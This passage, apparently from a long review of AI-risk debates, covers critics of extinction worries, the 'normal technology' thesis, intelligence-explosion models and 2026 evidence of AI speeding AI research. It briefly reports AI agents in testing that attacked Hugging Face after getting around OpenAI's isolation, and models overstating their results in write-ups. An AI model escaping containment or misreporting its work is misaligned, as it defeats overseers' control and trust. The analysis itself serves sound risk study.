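He has more hope for medicine that slows ageing. If people became confident that it would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than a 10-year wait does now. But new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world, so he doubts that weaker AI systems would lower death rates quickly.

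Finally, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds it. Bostrom's own analysis partly supports this demand, since it implies that the best date for building it for an 80-year-old may be reckless for a child. But a vote would not remove that conflict, because a majority that chose to wait would be deciding for the people who will die in the meantime.

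## The view that neither technology will outrun human control

Most people who hold this view expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, which would give humans time to adapt and stay in control. Those who discuss nanotechnology tend to think the same about it, although some critics, such as the chemist Richard Smalley, denied that self-copying molecular machines could work.

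### The reply to Joy

Within weeks of Bill Joy's essay, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a specialist in social and cultural studies at Berkeley, accused him of "tunnel vision" in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They thought Joy had followed the technology so closely that he lost sight of the people who might slow it down or redirect it.

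Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected a small nuclear plant in every home and pessimists expected an apocalypse, but neither happened. Environmentalists, people living near reactors, regulators and treaty negotiators slowed the technology "to a crawl". Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable only a year before Brown and Duguid wrote. Then consumers boycotted it, and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

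Brown and Duguid also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that they treat every step after the first as trivial. Drexler and Merkle had simulated molecular machines at Xerox's own research centre, and Brown and Duguid accepted that such machines were possible in theory. But nobody had described in detail how to get from a simulation to a working system, and Brown and Duguid thought useful systems were probably decades away.

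Brown and Duguid were right about that, and Joy's forecast was wrong. But this does little to confirm their theory about institutions, because engineers did not find a way to build an assembler, so protesters and regulators had hardly anything to stop. Their doubts about whether machines could learn or use language now look much weaker.

The nuclear example is also less reassuring than it looks, because some of the opposition to nuclear power came from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. People were learning by trial and error, and Bostrom thinks they can't rely on that for existential risks.

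Brown and Duguid were grateful to Joy for his warning. They pointed out that Thomas Malthus had predicted mass starvation and H. G. Wells had predicted that technology would crush society, and argued that both men's warnings helped to prevent what they predicted. If Brown and Duguid are right, their own confidence in society could become self-defeating, since people who are sure that institutions will cope have less reason to make them cope.

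The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected to Joy's proposal to relinquish some technologies. In an excerpt reprinted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have on balance been good or bad for society. He argues that if people cannot answer that even with hindsight, they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to give up. This is a good reason to doubt that people would give up the right ones, but it is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a new technology will turn out well.

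### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still have major effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

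They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products as separate stages. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to create simple apps. Each stage takes time, and a breakthrough in the first does not remove the delays in the others.

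The last stage can take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, electric power did little to raise productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Products can also be slow to develop, especially where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely test unreliable cars on every road.

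Medicine has the same kind of bottleneck. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. AI that made discovery instantaneous would only cut the total from twelve years to eight. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think people should look for faster ways to test drugs rather than treat the delay as fixed.

If this is right, premise 5 of the argument from speed is doubtful, because society will have decades to prepare even if AI methods improve very quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that people need not worry so much about how fast capabilities grow.

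But these delays mostly hold back people who want to use AI well. A criminal doesn't need the evidence, training and permission that a hospital does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another essay for the Knight Institute, where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

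A misaligned AI could also cause harm before its release to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting agents act on a network is already a kind of deployment. But AI companies do this every day during development, so the speed of development would then matter.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough.

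Another weakness is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe only what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities for the others. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there was a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Their essay is therefore better as a forecast of ordinary life with AI than as an argument that extinction is unlikely.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. What matters in their view is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and people who are using AI, not between AI and people working alone. (An October interview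 with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), took its title from this idea.)

They admit that the comparison fails in chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than play the moves the program suggests. But they think few important tasks are like chess, because most do not depend on very fast calculation, and in many others chance prevents anyone from doing much better than a skilled person already does.

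Narayanan and Kapoor draw two predictions from this. They expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams, nor at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test. They give little weight to an experiment in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly, so even an AI that outperformed every professional fundraiser would not refute the prediction.

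The idea of people working with AI also assumes that the AI works toward their goals. If a capable system pursued goals of its own, people would have to stop it with whatever other AI they still controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to prevent this by limiting the power AI systems acquire, however capable they become. MIRI expects such limits to fail against a superintelligence, so it cares greatly about the machine's goals.

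The Hugging Face incident provided some evidence for MIRI's side, since the agents got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. It shows that a leading company can fail to contain its agents even when it has strong reasons to do so, though it doesn't show that better barriers would also fail.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly but disagreed about its risks, which he thought might justify forbidding companies to release certain models. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures extraordinary because they restrict people who have not themselves caused harm, on the basis of harm that has not yet happened, and often bypass normal lawmaking.

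They also expect restrictions to stop working quickly. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are widely known and other developers catch up within months. (The data centres that Gan considers detectable might be one.)

Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, support them on the second point. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked out from them how to attack six versions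 of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest instead in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, people paid researchers to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing patches, rather than restricting access to computers. Tools that could find flaws on a scale no human could match were free to everyone, and defenders gained a lot from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Governments could guard against biological attacks, whether or not the attackers used AI, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping track of dangerous materials.

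The essay acknowledges that resilience is hard to achieve. For a time in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could shut down major shopping sites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are now at risk from attackers with AI. Resilience also requires many agencies and businesses to work together, and the United States government is bad at coordinating them. Restricting a few companies, by contrast, may take only one decision by the president.

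All this takes time, and attackers do not face the delays that slow everyone else. So, at least for misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor accept something very close to premises 4 and 5, and their disagreement with those who fear speed is mainly about the remedy. The gap narrowed further in 2026, when Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that slowing the pace of change can "buy valuable time", though they objected to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Resilience is also of limited use against extinction, because somebody has to survive to recover.

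Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more cautious about AI that improves itself. In their 2025 guide, they claimed that their thesis would hold even if AI could improve itself. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives AI that improves itself as an example. He still thinks that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, STABL, which will among other things measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. The three researchers say the agents do much better on tasks where success is easy to check.

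### Does talk of extinction serve companies or distract from other harms?

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it helps them sell AI. *Seedance Makes a Splash, Nvidia's AI-Guided Designs, Robots Learn to Forge*, an issue of The Batch newsletter, argues that the leading companies have a "strong incentive" to make their technology sound powerful, and that stories about AI taking over are the extreme case. A $10,000 subscription looks cheap next to the $100,000 annual salary of an employee it can supposedly replace.

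AI companies do have an incentive to warn that their products are dangerous, so their warnings should count for less than the same warnings from people with nothing to sell. But Good and Vinge gave their warnings long before these companies existed, and MIRI wants to ban what these companies are building. The companies also have an incentive to call their products safe.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vinge's, and call it "a scandal" that its ideas still shape discussion. But the origin of those ideas is poor evidence about whether they are true.

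A more common complaint is that fear of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, cites an October 2023 *Guardian* report in which an expert made this complaint. One respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, considered "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" the more pressing risk at present.

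The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial, and then said how worried they were about different dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

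This is good evidence that people can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about institutions, which have fixed budgets and limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature that spends a month on extinction cannot spend the same month on biased hiring software. But even if that is a bad use of its time, it does not make extinction less likely.

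### The evidence of 2026

The best recent evidence for the sceptics comes from Epoch AI, which tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from real work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch graded the results as it would grade an employee's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. An employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise it or start again.

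A careful person would have noticed some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about those models. In general, the models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks requiring judgment.

Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

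The result supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in less than a month. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so the finding that no model passed partly reflects which tasks remained. A system that would make a poor employee can also still be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, resulted partly from a mistake by the agents.

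Progress in mathematics is harder for the sceptics to explain. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch uses to test AI. The best model scored about 5 percent on the hardest tier when that tier was launched in July 2025, according to the news outlet QbitAI. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 98 percent for *GPT-6 Astra*. Narayanan and Kapoor have always warned that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness, but OpenAI says the model has also helped to do what mathematicians actually do, which is solve problems that had long been open.

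They could answer that mathematics is unusually like chess. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it without a slow real-world test such as a clinical trial. This is a reasonable defence, and it fits Epoch's finding that the models struggle with judgment. But it weakens their original claim, because AI has overtaken people in more than the few narrow areas the claim seemed to allow.

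Adoption has been fast too. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that 40 percent of American adults had taken up generative AI within two years, compared with 20 percent for personal computers within three. They considered the comparison misleading, partly because it left out how much people used AI. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has since more than doubled. He adds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

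The historian of technology Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), thinks people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores. People can also use a technology every day without reorganising their work around it. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they rebuilt their factories around them. But a company can give an AI system access to its files and accounts in an afternoon, without reorganising anything, and a misaligned system could do a great deal of damage with that access.

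## Will AI improve itself faster than people can respond?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each improvement would come faster than the last or be harder to find. Economists and forecasters have since worked out what the answer depends on. In 2026, outsiders had their first chance to measure part of this inside a leading AI company.

### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. When they find more efficient software, the same chips can run more or faster AI researchers, which improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on what forecasters call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

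Say the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. From then on, the AI researchers get twice as much done each month. If r is 2, the second doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the first, so it needs only 71 percent of the time, a little over four months. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes four times as much research, and it needs a year even though the researchers work twice as fast. The pattern then repeats:

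| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| Fifth | 6 weeks | 6 months | 8 years |
| Tenth | 8 days | 6 months | 256 years |
| All ten together | 20 months | 5 years | 511 years |

An r above 1 can't last forever, because there must be some limit to what a given chip can do. But an explosion that stopped after ten doublings would still make software about a thousand times as efficient, in less time than many legislatures take to pass a law.

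Nobody knows r for AI research as a whole. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used values from 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 model, a range that covers both the explosion and the fading. Automation could still be harmful if r is low. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress would become much faster once AI took over the research, whether or not it kept accelerating.

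### Three brakes

The number r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. If the difficulty rises slowly, faster researchers can more than offset it.

The table leaves out the second brake, the need for computing power to run experiments. A researcher who thinks twice as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the labour alone raises research effort by only 41 percent. In that model, the loop speeds up only if r is above 2. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 26 percent longer than the one before.

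Finally, some tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI now produces so much code that the people who review it have become a bottleneck. To see what remains for people to do, Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

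### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known case against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence, and that its leading defenders in philosophy have offered little. He also gives reasons to think it won't happen: good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physics limits how far hardware can improve. Even large gains in hardware may add little intelligence. For example, decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs.

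His evidence on ideas comes partly from the chip industry. To keep doubling the density of chips every two years, companies needed about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That is a striking fall in productivity, but it does not imply a low r. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings of research effort, and in the same period chip density doubled more than 20 times. This gives an r of about 5, far more than the loop requires. (The calculation counts researchers and leaves out the ever more expensive factories, so it probably flatters them.)

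The argument from chess depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A steady gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in those odds. The argument holds only if ratings are closer than odds to what matters in research, and nobody has shown which is closer.

Physical limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but they don't prevent one from starting. The objection that some steps in research will stay slow is much stronger, because an explosion requires every important part of research to speed up, and people who defend the idea can't show in advance that none will lag behind.

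Thorstad was also right that, when he wrote, defenders had little direct evidence that AI would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But the argument that rapid development threatens survival requires only that AI improve faster than people can make it safe.

### AI's share in its own research

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In March it surveyed 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. Such estimates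 can be badly wrong. In an experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up was threefold for its May 2025 model and 52-fold for its April 2026 model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

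In a longer project, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

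Judgment is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

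By September, Anthropic was publishing figures for how much of its research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the headline figure, that Claude led about a quarter of the work, but this figure depends heavily on what counts as leading.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the eightfold rise in code has increased researchers' output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, then under a standard economic model each now gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much done. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same job, and roughly adjusting for this lowers the figure to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Some of his colleagues disagree, partly because people also use AI to produce code they would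 never have bothered to write by hand.

### Has progress already sped up?

More output from researchers does not guarantee faster progress. The best outside evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with a combined effort equal to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Using an index that combines many tests, they compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with the earlier trend and found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

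METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the investigators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index also consists of well-defined tasks, which are what AI does best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in early 2026 and no change in the trend. The faster trend is visible only in the company's unreleased models.

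Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take much on trust.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by about ten times, though with wide uncertainty. This is close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better software, so if training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Better software takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.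 The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the estimate further.

Her estimate is alarming, but it also implies that progress already faces strong limits, since researchers who work ten times as fast make only twice as much progress. It is hard to reconcile with Kwa's figure of 2.5. Kwa counted only the help from coding agents in the second quarter, so the two figures could both be right if AI became far more useful over the summer, but otherwise one of the methods is wrong.

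Better models have added much more research labour than Davidson expected, but these results tell him less about whether that labour will run into a shortage of experiments. They count against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps without more chips, but not against the view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case software could not improve much faster than hardware for long. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but that it "could still go either way".

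### Can AI do the research alone?

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that was new to them. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was not new to them.

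This is a hard standard, because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked. Many human projects fail too, and a good researcher with the same budget might not have found that method either. But the gap is large, and the overstated reports are a separate problem, because a research loop that runs without people has to detect its own failures.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on something closer to ordinary scientific work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and allowed six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it. Still, they were better placed than most reviewers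 to notice a shallow answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such studies are needed because most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, while success in much of research is harder to verify.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can double the speed of research that people direct without being able to direct it itself. How long this inability protects people depends on how much direction the research needs. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If so, a few people with good judgment could direct an enormous amount of automated work. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading this way, with full self-improvement as a further possibility.

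### When might AI surpass the experts?

The AI Futures Project has the most dramatic recent forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest reason is METR's assessment, which they take to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

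They then extended several trends to estimate when AI could replace the best researchers. Staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs gave late 2027. In their main model, the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 have a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from one company over little more than a year. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

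Their record is mixed. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Since then, the group has moved its forecast dates earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large change in November came from a single report.

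The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view for a different reason. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that a field where AI had achieved little can fill with AI results within a year. But testing a new training method, unlike checking a proof, may require a large and expensive experiment.

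Ege Erdil, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with Barnett and Besiroglu, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted in late November, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long argued that computing power and data limit AI progress more than the supply of researchers does, so automating the researchers would help less than others expect. He gave these figures three weeks after METR's assessment came out, so its findings evidently leave room for dates later than 2027.

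In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. The panel answered before METR's assessment and before most of the year's results in mathematics, so some members would probably give earlier dates now. Because the question covers every such occupation, a single profession that AI struggles with could also delay that date by many years without delaying an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to be good only at AI research.

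The dates therefore conflict less than they seem to, but Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to keep accelerating progress with roughly the chips they have, and Erdil doubts this.

### What would settle it

The decisive test is whether equal gains in AI keep taking less time while computing power grows no faster than before. METR, or another group with similar access, could repeat its assessment every few months at several companies. Suppose the speed-up rises from about 2 in the autumn of 2026 to 4 a year later, with no extra growth in computing power. Gains in AI would then be speeding up further gains. If the speed-up stays near 2 while AI takes over more and more of the research, other limits on progress are outweighing AI's growing contribution. A partial answer could come during 2027. A full answer has to wait until AI does nearly all the research, because until then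 the tasks left to people might be the ones that limit its pace.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests other signs to watch, such as how researchers divide their time, how much companies spend on computing compared with staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people overseeing them. Outsiders currently see little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

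The table above shows why. With an r of 2, the first three doublings take 13 months and the other seven take less than seven months in total. After the second doubling, the only sign of an explosion would be that it took about four months instead of six, and METR's current estimate is too uncertain to detect a difference of that size. By the time the trend was obvious, most of the time to respond would be gone.

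Assessment also takes time. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this nearly four months after 15 July, a delay almost as long as the second doubling would take.

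## Does more time buy more safety?

Slowing AI development gives researchers more time to work on safety, but it also adds state risk because people live longer with the systems that already exist. Delay by itself leaves step risk unchanged. It therefore helps only if people use the extra time to remove more danger than the delay adds.

*On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that safety progress takes time at every stage of development. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much safety a month of research adds. Gan built a model to show how much depends on that amount.

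### Gan's model

In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. The model's takeoff begins when AI fully automates software engineering. Development speeds up because the company's own AI models do research, and by the end the same chips produce progress ten times as fast as at the start.

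Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects people from every later system as well as the present one. The hazard in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

where pace is the capability gained per month. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

A regulator in the model wants to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a set limit and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

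### Thirty months to make AI safe

At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when AI moves through the upper half of the capability range. The hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 at the end. A month at that final rate would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

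Gan sets the ceiling on the hazard at 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final system would carry a hazard about 57 times as high, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With every chip devoted to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months.

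The company has 30 months, 18 for takeoff at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. While it uses every chip for safety research, it cannot develop anything. If that research were only 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take all 30 months. If the research were any less productive, the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

Gan's solution is for the company to spend a year putting all its computing power into safety research and developing nothing. Then it follows the full-speed path a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so an eighth of them can do the work that half would have done a year earlier. The other seven eighths continue safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent.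 At the assumed productivity, it is 2 percent.

Customers get nothing for 30 months, but Gan puts their loss at only 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Computing power grows about a thousandfold over the five years, so most of the value comes near the end. This estimate is hard to take literally because, in the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the rules are. A company that sold nothing for two and a half years could hardly sustain that growth.

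In a gentler version, which is easier to imagine, the company spends seven and a half months learning, then gives about 21 percent of its computing power to development, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years, but about half of the value from the first two. The risk is again 8 percent, but this version stays within the risk ceiling only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes.

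The ceiling alone limits the total risk much less than these results suggest. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk is much lower in Gan's scenario because the hazard approaches the ceiling only near the end. Likewise, if three companies each stayed at the AI Futures Project's limit of 1 percent a month, their combined risk would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 59 percent over 30. Limiting the total hazard over the whole period would avoid this problem.

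### Where the numbers come from

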